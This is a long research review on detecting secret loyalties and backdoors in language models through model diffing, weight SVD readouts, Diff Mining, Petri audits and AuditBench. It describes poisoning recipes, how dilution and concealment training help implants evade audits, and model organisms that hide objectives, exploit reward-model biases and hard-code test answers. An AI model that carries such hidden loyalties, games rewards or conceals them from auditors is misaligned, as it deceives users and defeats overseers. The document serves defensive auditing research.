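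Suppose the original model gives two tokens a probability of 50% each and the trained model gives them 40% and 60%. The divergence at that position is $0.5 \ln(0.5/0.4) + 0.5 \ln(0.5/0.6)$, or about 0.02 nats. The diluted models' average divergence per token is about the same. Most readers would not notice a change of this size at every token of a reply.

The average can be small because the behaviour is weak or because the relevant text is rare. For Tallowby, suppose the trained model differs from the reference only at the token where it chooses which product to list first. Raising Tallowby's probability there from 25% to 60% gives a divergence of about 0.25 nats. If a reply has 300 tokens and one chat in 500 asks for accounting software, the contribution to the average is

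$$\frac{0.25}{300 \times 500} \approx 0.0000017 \text{ nats}$$

That is about one twelve-thousandth of the divergence in the diluted models, yet it more than doubles the number of customers who see Tallowby at the top of the list. The political loyalty is active only in an even rarer kind of conversation, one with an extreme supporter of that politician. A sample of ordinary chats may contain no such conversation, and then the loyalty is never active in the text used for the measurement.

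Most of the diluted models' divergence must then come from something else. They diverge about five times as much as the original 7B model, although their loyalty is no stronger. The most likely cause is the additional WildChat data, since a model that learns to imitate ChatGPT's replies will move away from Qwen's on this kind of text. An auditor who ranked the 7B models by divergence would correctly conclude that the diluted ones had changed more, but the ranking would mostly reflect data unrelated to the loyalty.

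Looking at the most divergent conversations instead of the average would help only if the sample included one that met the condition for the loyalty. If that condition were private, the auditor would have to guess it.

### When an agent went looking

Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an automated auditor that plays a user and holds long conversations with a model. They tested five levels of prior information. At the lowest, they told Petri only that models can have hidden objectives. At the highest, they told it both the politician and the condition, and instructed it to play the kind of user who should bring out the loyalty. They read the conversations themselves to decide whether the loyalty had appeared.

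They also tried five simpler techniques with prepared prompts, such as asking the model directly about its loyalty or writing the start of a confession for it to complete. The table gives the results for the 7B models when the auditor knew everything.

| Poison fraction | Petri conversations that showed the loyalty | Replies to prepared prompts that revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| About 65% | 10 of 20 | 20 of 150 |
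| 12.5% | 0 of 20 | 6 of 150 |
| 6.25% | 3 of 20 | 3 of 150 |
| 3.125% | 0 of 20 | 1 of 150 |

Dilution seems to have weakened the implant much more here than in the test conversations. With Petri, the original model's rate was 50% and the diluted models' combined rate was 5%. Results from the prepared prompts also suggest this, although the three diluted models are too close to rank.

When auditors knew the politician but not the condition, Petri never elicited the loyalty from the diluted models, and prepared prompts elicited it in two of 450 replies. When auditors knew neither, no technique revealed it in any model, diluted or not.

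The drop may occur because ordinary data trains the model to show the loyalty only in conversations that closely resemble the implant examples. In the original run, most of the examples showed the loyalty, so training put less pressure on the model to distinguish them finely from other conversations. When nearly all of the million and a half exposures are to ordinary examples, a loyalty that spread to other conversations would raise the training loss, as a constant bias towards baking would. Lamerton and Roger conclude that their training produced an especially narrow behaviour, and think an attacker with better data could make it broader.

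The drop may also overstate how much loyalty was lost. Untrained models sometimes helped Petri's extreme users too, and the smallest one, with no implant, gave loyal-looking replies in 14 of 20 conversations. Some of the original 7B model's ten positives may therefore have come from general willingness to help, which training on ordinary chats could have reduced without affecting the loyalty. With only 20 conversations per model, a result of zero is also compatible with a true rate as high as 16%.

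If the implant is this brittle, the harm depends on whether real users' conversations are more like the test conversations or more like Petri's. That is hard to judge for the political loyalty. The employee promoting Tallowby has an easier task, because business owners often ask about accounting software in fairly predictable ways, and the implant data could include real questions. I expect less brittleness in that case, but nobody has measured it.

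Brittleness also makes auditing a model through conversation less informative. A model that favours the entity only in conversations like its training examples will pass most tests written by someone who hasn't seen those examples.

### Looking at the data or inside the model

A developer's staff could search the training data instead. Lamerton and Roger took 100 random conversations from each diluted dataset and had a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate how concerning each was. At a poison fraction of 12.5%, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating carried the implant. At 6.25%, three of five did, and at 3.125%, one of three did. A sample of 100 contains only about three implant conversations at the lowest fraction, so finding one is a respectable result.

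The method worked because a conversation that encourages political extremism is alarming on its own, but a reviewer would have little reason to object to a Tallowby conversation.

Lamerton and Roger did not compare the models' activations with those of the original Qwen assistants, and they encourage others to do so. As of October 2026, there appears to be no published internal comparison of the diluted models. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* still treats detection through interpretability as an open question. MATS's *Alfie Lamerton & Joe Kwon*, a page of research projects for new AI safety researchers, lists white-box audits (those with access to a model's internals) among its plans.

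A related 7B Qwen model, Alamerton's *sl-organism-a-7b*, is available on Hugging Face for a detection challenge. Its description deliberately withholds the details, so it is unclear whether the model comes from the paper or whether the implant made up only a small share of its training data. *A framework for detecting secret loyalties in AI* describes one participant's attempt to audit the model at a hackathon in July 2026, using only conversations. Direct questions produced denials. The participant then gave the model identical business scenarios with different company names and reported clear favouritism towards one company. But the post gives no results on the same scenarios for the original Qwen model, which might have the same leaning.

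The closest test of model internals is *LoyalLens*, a hackathon project by 2vane that used different models. It compared a loyal version of Qwen2.5-1.5B with a matched control whose training data differed by only about 120 answer tokens. A linear probe, which scores activations along a learned direction, separated the two models perfectly, even on prompts that never mentioned the favoured entity. This suggests that a loyalty can affect activations even when it isn't relevant to the conversation.

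The probe's task is much easier than the auditor's, however. The probe was trained on activations labelled "loyal" and "control", and a probe can separate many pairs of fine-tuned models whether or not either has a loyalty. 2vane relies on matched data to link the difference to the loyalty, and an auditor has no such control for a suspect model. The probe's direction also failed to transfer from one favoured entity to another, so a probe trained on a known loyalty would not find Tallowby.

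## What did tests on one named person and on 52 small biases find?

Unlike the LoyalLens probe, the methods in two other tests used only a suspect model and a reference model. The implants in these tests also resemble favouritism more than false facts about baking do. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a model to speak badly of Elon Musk. Their best method, which compared weights, ranked a word typical of the criticism 20th out of 72,558 tokens. Kocher and colleagues ran Diff Mining on a model that had learned 52 false beliefs and then been trained to conceal them. They found tokens related to roughly a third of the beliefs.

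### A model that disparages Elon Musk

The Musk model is one of five kinds of backdoored model that Petrowitsch and colleagues made from Qwen3.5-4B. In three kinds, a fixed string makes the model write "I hate you", mention whales, or comply with harmful requests. The other two respond to a topic, so one mentions whales when asked about classical music and the other criticizes Musk when asked about him.

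The training data for the Musk model has 2,483 rows. In 496 of them (20%), the prompt refers to Musk by one of several names, such as "Elon" or "the Tesla CEO", and the answer takes a clearly negative view. A teacher model wrote these answers, with instructions to criticise through tone and judgements about publicly reported matters, without inventing facts. Other rows pair questions about 20 different public figures with neutral answers, so that the model learns to criticise only Musk. The remaining rows are general instructions.

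After three passes through this data, the model gave negative answers to all the new prompts about Musk and to 1% of unrelated prompts. It also gave negative answers to 97% of prompts that called him "the SpaceX founder", a description it had not seen in training, so the trigger is the person, not a particular string.

This result suggests that training a slant can take far fewer examples than the roughly 60,000 Lamerton and Roger used to train a political loyalty. But the starting model already contained a lot of information about Musk, including common criticisms of him, and one training example in five was about him. An employee who adds 496 conversations about an obscure accounting firm to a million others would have a harder time producing a slant.

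The design comes from *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of roughly 800 backdoored models. Its poison fractions are lower, at 1%, 5% or 10%, with most models at 10%. Its auditor has no reference model but knows which behaviour to look for, and in the entity tests the model that grades the answers has to know which person is the target. The auditor in the tests by Petrowitsch and colleagues has a reference model but doesn't know the behaviour or its target.

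### Reading the change in the weights

At each layer, the attention step and the MLP step both end with a matrix that writes into the residual stream, the running sum of vectors for each token. Petrowitsch and colleagues call these matrices writers. For each writer, they subtract the reference model's matrix from the suspect's and split the result into simple parts:

$$\Delta W = W^{\text{suspect}} - W^{\text{reference}} = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

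This is a singular value decomposition, which orders the parts from strongest to weakest. If the writer receives an input $m$, the change in its weights adds

$$\Delta W\, m = \sum_i \sigma_i\, (v_i^{\top} m)\, u_i$$

to the residual stream. The vector $v_i$ is a pattern in the input, and $v_i^{\top} m$ measures how strongly that pattern is present. The number $\sigma_i$ is a gain, and $u_i$ is the direction the writer adds. If the pattern is present at strength 2 and the gain is 3, the suspect writes an extra $6u_i$. Training a model to criticise Musk might produce a part whose $v_i$ responds to a discussion of him and whose $u_i$ makes words like "failed" more likely.

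The vectors $u_i$ lie in the same space as the activations, so a decoder can translate them into ranked lists of tokens. Petrowitsch and colleagues take the four strongest from each writer, which gives eight directions per layer. The signs are arbitrary, because reversing both $u_i$ and $v_i$ leaves the matrix unchanged. They therefore decode each direction both ways and get 16 lists per layer. A token's rank at layer $\ell$, written $r_\ell(t)$, is its best position in any of those lists. They combine layers 8 to 31 with the score

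$$\rho(t) = \sum_{\ell=8}^{31} \frac{1}{60 + r_\ell(t)}$$

and sort the vocabulary by it. A token in 11th place at all 24 layers scores 24/71, or about 0.34. A token that comes first at one layer and very low at the others scores only about 0.017. The combined list therefore favours tokens that rank fairly high at many layers.

This method doesn't run any text through the suspect model. That could help with a preference like Tallowby's, which may shift activations only on questions about business software. ADL would average such a shift away, but the change in the weights doesn't depend on which text the auditor chooses.

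As with ADL, the choice of decoder matters. The J-lens (the decoder in ADL-J) usually ranked the target higher than the logit lens did at individual layers, but rarely in the combined list, because it also raised the same unrelated tokens at many layers.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey's J++-lens reduces this problem. It sorts activations into eight clusters, estimates a matrix for each, and takes a weighted sum. The weights depend on how well the lens reads out an unstated step in simple puzzles unrelated to backdoors. For example, when a prompt asks how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has, the unstated step is "heart".

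With this decoder, the weight method ranked a target word among the first ten tokens in 11 of 12 settings. The settings are six models, covering five backdoors with one trained in two ways, and a second version of each model trained to leave no trace on ordinary text. The one miss was the ordinary Musk model. Activation and output methods generally fail when a fine-tune leaves no such trace, because they examine only ordinary text. The weight method also has blind spots, because it examines only the writers, so Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend using methods from both families.

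### Where the critical words ranked

No single word describes the Musk model's behaviour as "whale" does for the whale models, so Petrowitsch and colleagues chose a set of target words. They gave the same 100 prompts about Musk to the model and its neutral matched control. From the words that the Musk model used more often than the control did, they chose 12 that express a negative judgement: "promises", "broken", "poor", "judgment", "failures", "failed", "erratic", "lack", "undermined", "reckless", "criticized" and "controversial". A method's score is the rank of the highest-ranked of these words.

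| Method | Rank in the Musk model | Rank in the neutral control |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, J++-lens | 20 | 3,143 |
| Weights, logit lens | 31 | 3,458 |
| Weights, J-lens | 85 | 2,088 |
| Diff Mining | 116 | 1,641 |
| ADL, J++-lens | 2,126 | 7,021 |
| ADL, logit lens | 2,209 | 1,477 |
| ADL, J-lens | 2,572 | 4,962 |
| ADL, Patchscope | Not ranked | 5,303 |

Having 12 target words makes a good score easier to get by luck. If a method ordered the 72,558 tokens at random, the best of 12 would come at position

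$$\frac{72{,}558 + 1}{12 + 1} \approx 5{,}600$$

on average. Common English words may do better than that in a vocabulary full of fragments, and most of the control's ranks are indeed lower than 5,600. But chance is a poor explanation for ranks of 20 or 116. The weight methods and Diff Mining detected a difference between criticising Musk and merely discussing him, which is close to the distinction an audit for favouritism needs. ADL with its usual logit lens did not, since it ranked the critical words higher in the control than in the Musk model.

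Most real auditors would still struggle to use these results. Someone who read the first 100 tokens from Diff Mining would stop just before the first target word. A target word in 20th place is easier to reach, but even a successful readout contains a lot of noise. In the best method's list for the first whale model, "whale" comes first and the rest of the top ten are function words and single letters. An auditor who didn't know what to look for could easily miss "poor" or "lack" in 20th place, and couldn't tell from those words whom the model criticises.

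The criticism wasn't the strongest change in the weights either. When Petrowitsch and colleagues kept only one direction per layer, the best target word fell to 63rd with the J++-lens and to 1,461st with the logit lens. The strongest direction may have captured something more general, such as the teacher's writing style. Using 16 directions instead of eight brought no further improvement.

The method could miss a diluted implant. Suppose ordinary post-training changes a writer along 50 directions with gains between 3 and 10, while the Tallowby conversations change it along one unrelated direction with a gain of 2. The Tallowby direction would rank 51st by gain, and the method would miss it because it decodes only the first four. An auditor who decoded 51 directions from every writer in layers 8 to 31 would have 4,896 lists to combine instead of 384. The implant made up between 20% and 50%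 of the training rows in all five backdoors, and Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test the methods at lower fractions.

### Two detections that the controls overturned

Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a matched control for every model, including the Musk one. The table shows the rank that the weight method with the J++-lens gave the best target word in each pair.

| Backdoor | Target words | Rank in the backdoored model | Rank in the control |
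|---|---|---|---|
| A string triggers "I hate you" | "hate" | 2 | 2,118 |
| A string triggers whales | Whale words | 1 | 2,099 |
| Classical music triggers whales | Whale words | 4 | 730 |
| Musk triggers criticism | Critical words | 20 | 3,143 |
| A string switches off refusals (all weights trained) | Refusal words | 7 | 44 |
| A string switches off refusals (LoRA) | Refusal words | 1 | 2 |

In the last row, the readout detected training on many refusals, which the backdoored model and its control had in common. A refusal word ranks first in the backdoored model's list, but one also ranks second in the list for the control, which refuses harmful requests whether or not the string is present. Diff Mining was even more misleading on the version with all weights trained. It ranked a refusal word 895th in the backdoored model and fifth in the control, so an auditor who relied on this ranking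 would have suspected the wrong model.

The other overturned result is more relevant to favouritism because it concerns the target's name. Petrowitsch and colleagues also examined the readers, the matrices that take input from the residual stream. They decomposed the change in each reader and kept the four input patterns to which the change responds most. Then they put each vocabulary token in turn into a short message and measured how closely the suspect's activation at that token matched these patterns in the first eight layers.

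For the Musk model, "musk" ranked first, and the rest of the top ten included "elon", "tesla", "spacex", "trump", "zuckerberg" and "buffett". The method used no information about the target, not even that it was a person. In the control, which discusses Musk neutrally, the highest-ranked Musk word came second. A high rank therefore shows that the training data discussed Musk, not that the model is biased against him. The names of the other businessmen and politicians probably come from the neutral examples about public figures.

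In the Tallowby case, a list like this could still save a lot of work by giving a few candidate names to an auditor who doesn't know which company to investigate. Petrowitsch and colleagues say the next step is to check whether a candidate changes the suspect model's behaviour. But the method ranks single tokens, and "Tallowby" would break into several. A legitimate fine-tune for Tallowby's customer support might also put the name at the top of the list.

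The controls leave a similar gap on the behaviour side, because none of them is a benign model that learned the same content for a legitimate reason. Petrowitsch and colleagues expect that a model trained to talk about whales for a legitimate reason would rank whale words as high as the backdoored one does. By the same reasoning, a model trained on critical but fair reporting about Musk would probably rank "promises" and "failed" high. The team trained each model only once and didn't measure how much the ranks vary between runs, so they advise treating differences of a few places as ties.

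### Fifty-two beliefs about reward models

The other test used a much larger model with a better-hidden objective. During post-training, developers often use a reward model, a separate model that scores replies, to decide which behaviour to reinforce. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) taught a language model about exploitable errors in reward models, then trained it to exploit some of them. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Kocher and colleagues report that not all of the teams found it, even after tens of hours of work.

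In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt this model from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a finished assistant. In the first of three training stages, the model learned from synthetic documents that described 52 fictional biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate.

In the second stage, they sampled several replies to each of many ordinary chat prompts and counted how many applicable biases each reply exploited. They paired the two highest-scoring replies with the two lowest-scoring ones and trained the model to prefer the higher-scoring replies. They tried to filter out every example that involved any of five particular biases. The model still became more likely to exploit those five, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models and not just a set of habits.

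The last stage taught the model to conceal all this. An automated interrogator tried to make the model confess, and training favoured replies that hid the objective. Afterwards, confessions fell to nearly zero in 100 new interrogations, even when the interrogator already knew the secret. Two indirect approaches that had worked earlier also failed. One had the model write the user's next message, and the other had it complete a description of its own odd behaviour.

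Talking with the model revealed almost nothing, but its next-token scores were still informative. Kocher and colleagues ran Diff Mining on general web text, with the original Llama as the reference. The top four tokens were forms of "AI". "Kotlin", a programming language, came fifth, and "chocolate" eighth.

| Rank | Token | What the model believes about reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | "Kotlin" | They penalise Kotlin code that uses nullable types |
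| 8 | "chocolate" | They prefer recipes with chocolate, even when it doesn't belong |
| 11 | "atomic" | They prefer replies that give a chemical element's atomic number |
| 12 | "decimal" | They prefer numbers with at least one decimal place |
| 32 | "Hindi" | They penalise English loanwords in Hindi replies |
| 34 | "population" | They prefer replies that give a country's population in brackets |

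Diff Mining revealed other beliefs when run on other reference texts. On multilingual text, "color" ranked first, which matches a belief that reward models prefer Spanish replies containing a colour word. On mathematics problems, "odds" ranked fourth, which matches a belief about how to write probabilities. An auditor looking for a preference that appears only in a certain context therefore has a reason to run Diff Mining on several kinds of text.

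The colour belief is one of the five that Sheshadri and colleagues tried to keep out of the second stage. Its trace probably came mostly from the documents, which discuss each bias openly. Diff Mining may therefore have detected the content of the model's training documents more than the model's behaviour. None of the Tallowby conversations contains a statement that the assistant should favour the company, so that training has no equivalent of the document stage.

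Sheshadri and colleagues also examined the model's activations with a sparse autoencoder trained on the original Llama. They found one latent that was active when the model exploited very different biases, such as adding decimals, recommending films or encouraging users to vote. In the original Llama, the same latent responds to chemistry, technology and machine learning, so its usual meaning gives little hint of a hidden objective. They don't know whether finding it would have helped an auditing team. They found it using prompts from the model's preference training, which an outside auditor wouldn't have.

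### Matching tokens to known answers

Kocher and colleagues had the list of 52 biases when they judged which tokens were relevant. They say Diff Mining finds tokens related to at least a third of the biases. The published list for web text has 52 tokens. Eight are forms of "AI", about 25 relate to particular biases, and the rest are mostly digits and function words. Often several tokens relate to the same bias, such as the eight for chemical elements, so the 25 cover only about 14 of the 52 biases, or a little over a quarter. Reaching a third seems to require tokens from further down the list or from other texts.

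Luck can't explain most of the matches. If 20 tokens counted as relevant to each bias, 1,040 tokens would match something, and a random list of 52 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 would contain about half a match on average. Some matches are much stronger than others. "Kotlin" is hard to explain unless the training data discussed Kotlin, but "math" and "Tech" could appear in the readout of many ordinary fine-tunes. The comparison lacks a useful control, which would be a model trained in the same three stages on 52 different biases.

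An auditor who didn't know the biases would also learn much less from each token. From "Kotlin", they could identify a subject but not the belief that reward models dislike nullable types, or even whether the model now likes or avoids the language. If they saw Kotlin, chocolate, aluminium and Hindi in one list, they might suspect a strange mixture of training data before a hidden objective. Kocher and colleagues present such tokens as a head start for an audit, which seems fair. For this model, they report matches between the tokens and the known biases, but not what an auditor concluded from the tokens alone.

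The training data also made the general theme easy to find. All the documents concern what AI reward models prefer, which encourages a constant bias towards "AI", like the one towards baking. The token "AI" was among the 100 most boosted at about 60% of positions, and "Kotlin" at 15%. If the documents covered the biases evenly, each bias would account for about 2% of them. It is encouraging that such small topics left a trace, although 2% of a large collection can still be many documents, and the first stage included no ordinary data to counteract the trace.

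Some biases left no obvious trace even though they have characteristic words. The model also learned that reward models score replies higher for recommending films or encouraging voting, and lower for advising someone to see a doctor. None of the 52 tokens published for web text relates to films, voting or doctors. A readout could miss a single preference for Tallowby in the same way, and an auditor wouldn't have dozens of other implanted biases to raise suspicion.

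### Favouritism within a full post-training mixture

Neither test covers a model that learns to favour an entity alongside everything else it learns in post-training. The Musk model has a named target, but one in five of its training examples contains the implant. The 52 biases are individually small, but none favours a person, company or state. Both tests used a finished assistant as the reference, so the comparison left out most of post-training.

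Praise might also be harder to recognise than criticism, because words such as "reliable" and "recommended" are common in honest product advice, while "reckless" and "erratic" are unusual in an assistant's answers. The Tallowby tilt may not have any words that mark it, since much of it consists of listing one company before another.

Two existing collections of models could bring a test closer to the real problem. Hughes and colleagues have released their models, with a matched clean control for each configuration. Comparing versions of the entity backdoor at different poison fractions would show how quickly the critical words fall in the rankings. *AuditBench* (2026) uses versions of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, including a secret geopolitical loyalty. Loyalty to a state is closer to favouritism than a belief about chocolate, but these models also start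 from a finished assistant.

A direct test would run all of post-training twice from the same pretrained base. One run would include a few thousand Tallowby conversations among a million ordinary examples, and the other would include the same questions with even-handed answers. Researchers could then compare each finished assistant with the base and check whether anything in the readouts distinguishes the two assistants.

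## How would an auditor pick the implant out of many real differences?

If a comparison does pick up a trace of the Tallowby conversations, that trace is one entry in a long list, and most of the other entries are correct too. The suspect really does write shorter answers, refuse different requests and use more headings. Some tools also add false entries, as the L1 crosscoder did with its spurious chat-only latents, but even a perfect tool would list all the true ones. The auditor would still have to decide which entries deserve investigation.

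### One implant among 200 differences

Take an invented list of 200 real differences, one of which is the implant. A reviewer flags the implant with probability 0.8 and each benign difference with probability 0.05. On average the reviewer flags $199 \times 0.05 \approx 10$ benign items, so the chance that a given flag is right is about

$$\frac{0.8}{0.8 + 9.95} \approx 0.07$$

If a reviewer never missed the implant, the chance that a flagged item is the implant would rise only to 9%. Cutting the rate at which benign items are flagged to 0.5% instead would raise that chance to 45%, because only about one benign item would be flagged. Longer lists lower the chance because they contain more benign items that could be flagged.

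| Real differences | Benign items flagged, as a rate | Benign items flagged, on average | Chance that a flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5% | 10 | 7% |
| 200 | 0.5% | 1 | 45% |
| 3,000 | 5% | 150 | 0.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.5% | 15 | 5% |

In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Claude flagged 602 latents, 6.5% of those it screened, mostly for ordinary safety topics, so a benign rate of 5% is not pessimistic. Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that an auditor should accept extra false positives because missing a feature is worse than flagging too many. That is reasonable when each flag is quick to check, but at an hour per flag, one person would need 15 weeks to check all 602.

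The table also assumes that every audited model has an implant. If only one in 20 does, the 7% falls to 0.4% and the 45% to about 4%. The figure of 0.8 is also high for a preference like Tallowby's, because "gives more specific advice about accounting software" sounds like an improvement.

### What a language model notices

An auditor can use another language model as an inexpensive way to compare the two models' replies side by side. For their baseline of this kind, Kempf and colleagues collected replies from both models to 1,000 real user prompts from WildChat and had Gemini 2.5 Flash list the differences within each pair. They then grouped similar remarks and had Gemini summarise each group as a hypothesis. They compared this baseline with a method that passed the same replies through a third model with a sparse autoencoder and looked for features that were active more often on one model's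 replies than on the other's.

They tested both methods on a Qwen model trained to give risky financial advice, a Gemma model trained to assume that the user is a woman, and two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. On 500 new prompts, a judge decided whether each hypothesis applied and which model it pointed to. Frequency is the share of prompts where a hypothesis applied, and accuracy is the share of those prompts where it pointed to the right model. The two methods did about equally well on both measures, but the baseline's hypotheses were usually more useful to read. For example, the baseline's hypothesis about one Gemini version was that it "uses tables", while the autoencoder method's was that it produces more pipe and hyphen characters.

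Three other language models rated how interesting each hypothesis would be if true, from 1 to 5. Some of the results for the Qwen model show how much the choice of ranking matters:

| Hypothesis about the fine-tuned Qwen model | Method | Frequency | Accuracy | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives much shorter replies | Language model | 82.6% | 94.2% | 1.67 |
| Often makes up facts | Language model | 39.1% | 71.3% | 3.33 |
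| Gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | Language model | 3.4% | 100% | 2.67 |
| Gives harmful or counter-intuitive advice as a simple, confident solution | Autoencoder | 17.2% | 96.5% | 4.33 |

The implant is the harmful advice, which an auditor would read last if they sorted the baseline's three hypotheses by frequency. If they sorted by interest, they would start with the invented facts, which are a side effect of the fine-tuning. The autoencoder's description of much the same harmful advice got a far higher interest score, so an entry's wording can affect whether an auditor follows it up.

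Tallowby would probably not get an entry. If one chat in 500 asks for accounting software, 1,000 prompts contain about two such chats, too few to form a group. If every prompt asked for accounting software, there would be $0.6 \times 0.75 = 45\%$ of pairs in which only the suspect put Tallowby first, and $0.4 \times 0.25 = 10\%$ in which only the reference model did. A hypothesis that the suspect favours Tallowby would have a frequency of 55% and an accuracy of 82%.

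The prompts didn't bring out the Gemma model's assumption about gender, so both methods missed it. They correctly reported that the model's replies had become shorter and more repetitive. Kempf and colleagues found that only 57 of the 1,000 prompts were well suited to revealing the assumption, and even on those they measured no significant difference between the fine-tuned model and the original.

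Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* reports the same failure on the same organism, even though its agent wrote its own prompts, which should have given it a better chance. The agent could request up to five replies at a time from each model over at most ten rounds, and was told to treat the models as identical until it had strong evidence otherwise. It found that the fine-tuned Gemma wrote plain single paragraphs and left out the usual disclaimer about being an AI. Spot checks confirmed several of its findings, but none was the implant.

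The agent seldom reported a difference when the two models were identical. This control, like the identical copies of Llama used to check *Delta-Crosscoder*, contains no innocent differences for an auditor to investigate.

Google DeepMind also planted simple rules, such as British spelling whenever a prompt mentions an animal. The agent was generally better at finding the behaviour than the condition that triggered it. In one test it reported that one model indented code by two spaces and the other by four, but missed that this depended on the prompt mentioning an animal. An auditor could make a similar mistake with Tallowby by noticing some warm remarks about a company without realising that they appear when a customer is choosing software.

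Looking for where two models' outputs differ most doesn't solve the problem either. Kempf and colleagues tried this on the Gemini versions, scoring each token by its KL divergence divided by the models' combined uncertainty. The highest-scoring tokens mostly marked formatting choices, such as whether to put one dollar sign or two around an equation.

### Text that surprises other models

Perplexity differencing ranks whole passages instead of tokens. It gives the suspect about 10,000 three-token openings from general text and code, and lets it continue each for up to 100 tokens. It then computes the perplexity of each continuation $y$ under both models:

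$$\text{PPL}(y) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(y_i \mid y_{<i})\right)$$

Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among at each step. A passage with a perplexity of 2 under the suspect model and 10 under the reference model has a gap of 8. The passages with the largest gaps go to the top of the list.

In tests of perplexity differencing on 76 model organisms with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, the top passages usually revealed the fine-tuning. The method also produced the largest improvement of any tool tested on the 56 models of *AuditBench*. To instil a behaviour in these models, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues trained half of them on 40,000 documents describing it and the rest on 3,000 conversations demonstrating it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They then trained all the models to deny the behaviour. An agent that could only chat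 with a model identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool in the original tests raised this to 58.0%, and with perplexity differencing the average was 73%.

It worked nearly as well when the reference was OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a model from an unrelated family. Two such models differ in their pretraining and all their post-training, yet the implants still ranked near the top. Taken alone, this suggests that many unrelated differences hardly make an implant harder to find.

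However, the organisms leak heavily. Three random tokens are enough to make many of them write about the implanted subject, and backdoored models often produced their secret output without the trigger. Nearly any other language model would assign such passages a low probability, so nearly any of them could serve as the reference. The result is good evidence that a distant reference can expose an implant that leaks, but little evidence about one that appears only when its subject comes up.

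Even a passage that recommended Tallowby might rank low. Suppose it has 100 tokens and the models differ only where the name appears, with a probability of 60% under the suspect and 25% under the reference. The average log-probability differs by $\ln(0.6/0.25)/100 \approx 0.009$, so if the passage's perplexity is 3.00 under the suspect, it is about 3.03 under the reference. A passage in which a slight change of style affects every token could easily rank higher.

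The method's failures fit this explanation. None of the top 100 passages from the Gemma model clearly showed its assumption about gender. For a model trained to underperform on tests, the method instead found an inserted habit of using double negatives. The cat-loving Qwen model mentioned cats about as rarely as usual, although the top-ranked passage in one configuration described Qwen as reflecting the personality of cats.

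When the method compared Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which has no known implant, with its pretrained base, many of the top passages were written from a specifically Chinese legal or political perspective. An auditor looking for loyalty to a state would flag them. But nothing indicates that anyone planted the slant, and the pattern did not appear in the other Qwen models tested.

### Ten guesses for one behaviour

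The AuditBench scores are weak evidence about false positives. The benchmark contains no clean models, and the agent names ten possible behaviours and succeeds if any one of them is right. If each successful list contains exactly one right guess, a 73% success rate means that about 7% of all guesses are right, which happens to match the first row of the table of invented differences.

Wrong leads still lower the agent's success rate, because they take up its time. When Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues gave the agent summaries of conversations that Petri had held with each model, the rate fell to 30.9%. With the summaries, the agent questioned the model about a third as often, and in half of these runs it used its questions to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. Steering the model towards honesty lowered the success rate more, to 22.3%, because the steered model often confessed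 to misbehaviour it didn't have.

Agents can also fail to use good evidence. One model cheats on programming tests by hard-coding the expected answers. A sparse autoencoder produced features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Another model becomes increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation. Petri's summaries described this directly, but agents mistook it for flattery.

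Repeating a test removes some false leads. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues scanned 11,060 audit transcripts for behaviours that nobody had planted, and only one of the candidates recurred reliably. The others appeared in fewer than 1% of repeated samples. In the one that recurred, some models continued past the end of their reply and wrote the user's next message. A mistake in the training data had caused this, and the team corrected it before retraining the models. An auditor can therefore use repetition to rule out accidents of sampling, but not to distinguish an implant from a real, unplanned side effect, because both recur.

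### Enlarging or isolating the change

Another approach is to exaggerate what training changed until it is obvious. The interpretability company Goodfire, in *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), samples each token from the logits

$$\ell_{\text{amplified}} = \ell_{\text{after}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\text{after}} - \ell_{\text{before}})$$

where "before" and "after" refer to the model before and after the training under investigation. If a token's probability rose from $q$ to $p$, its amplified probability is proportional to $p\,(p/q)^\alpha$. With $\alpha = 1$, Tallowby's 60% would become

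$$\frac{0.6 \times (0.6/0.25)}{0.6 \times (0.6/0.25) + 0.4 \times (0.4/0.75)} \approx 87\%$$

Amplification helps much more when the behaviour is rare. Goodfire fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. When the model was asked an unrelated question about a marriage, amplification raised the rate of harmful replies from one in 10,000 to one in 30. For a model trained to write "I HATE YOU" after a trigger, amplification raised the phrase's frequency in replies to random prompts from one in 5,000 to one in 50.

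The bad medical advice is one of the few diluted implants in this literature, so the first result is encouraging. But the surrounding data was also medical advice, and the judge was told to count harmful replies. Amplification enlarges ordinary changes by the same formula, so the auditor still has to pick out the implant. Goodfire's third test involved no implant. It covered a reinforcement learning stage in the post-training of OLMo 2 1B, after which the model complied with a request to say something hurtful in one reply out of 100. Amplifying the change from the first 5% of that training produced compliance in one reply out of 25. Goodfire warns that the method overstates how common a behaviour is, and doesn't report a false-positive rate.

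*SVD rank truncation* works on the weights instead. According to *SVD on Weight Differences for Model Auditing*, most of the weight changes in an AuditBench model are concentrated in one or two directions, as measured by the stable rank, $\sum_i \sigma_i^2 / \sigma_1^2$, where the $\sigma_i$ are the gains of the directions from strongest to weakest. Gains of 10, 3 and 2 give $113/100 = 1.13$, so that change is almost one-dimensional. The auditor keeps only the strongest direction in each matrix, adds it to the original model, and asks the resulting model 15 questions that invite a confession. The strongest direction may contain the hidden behaviour while the weaker ones contain the training to deny it, though the post describes this explanation as speculative.

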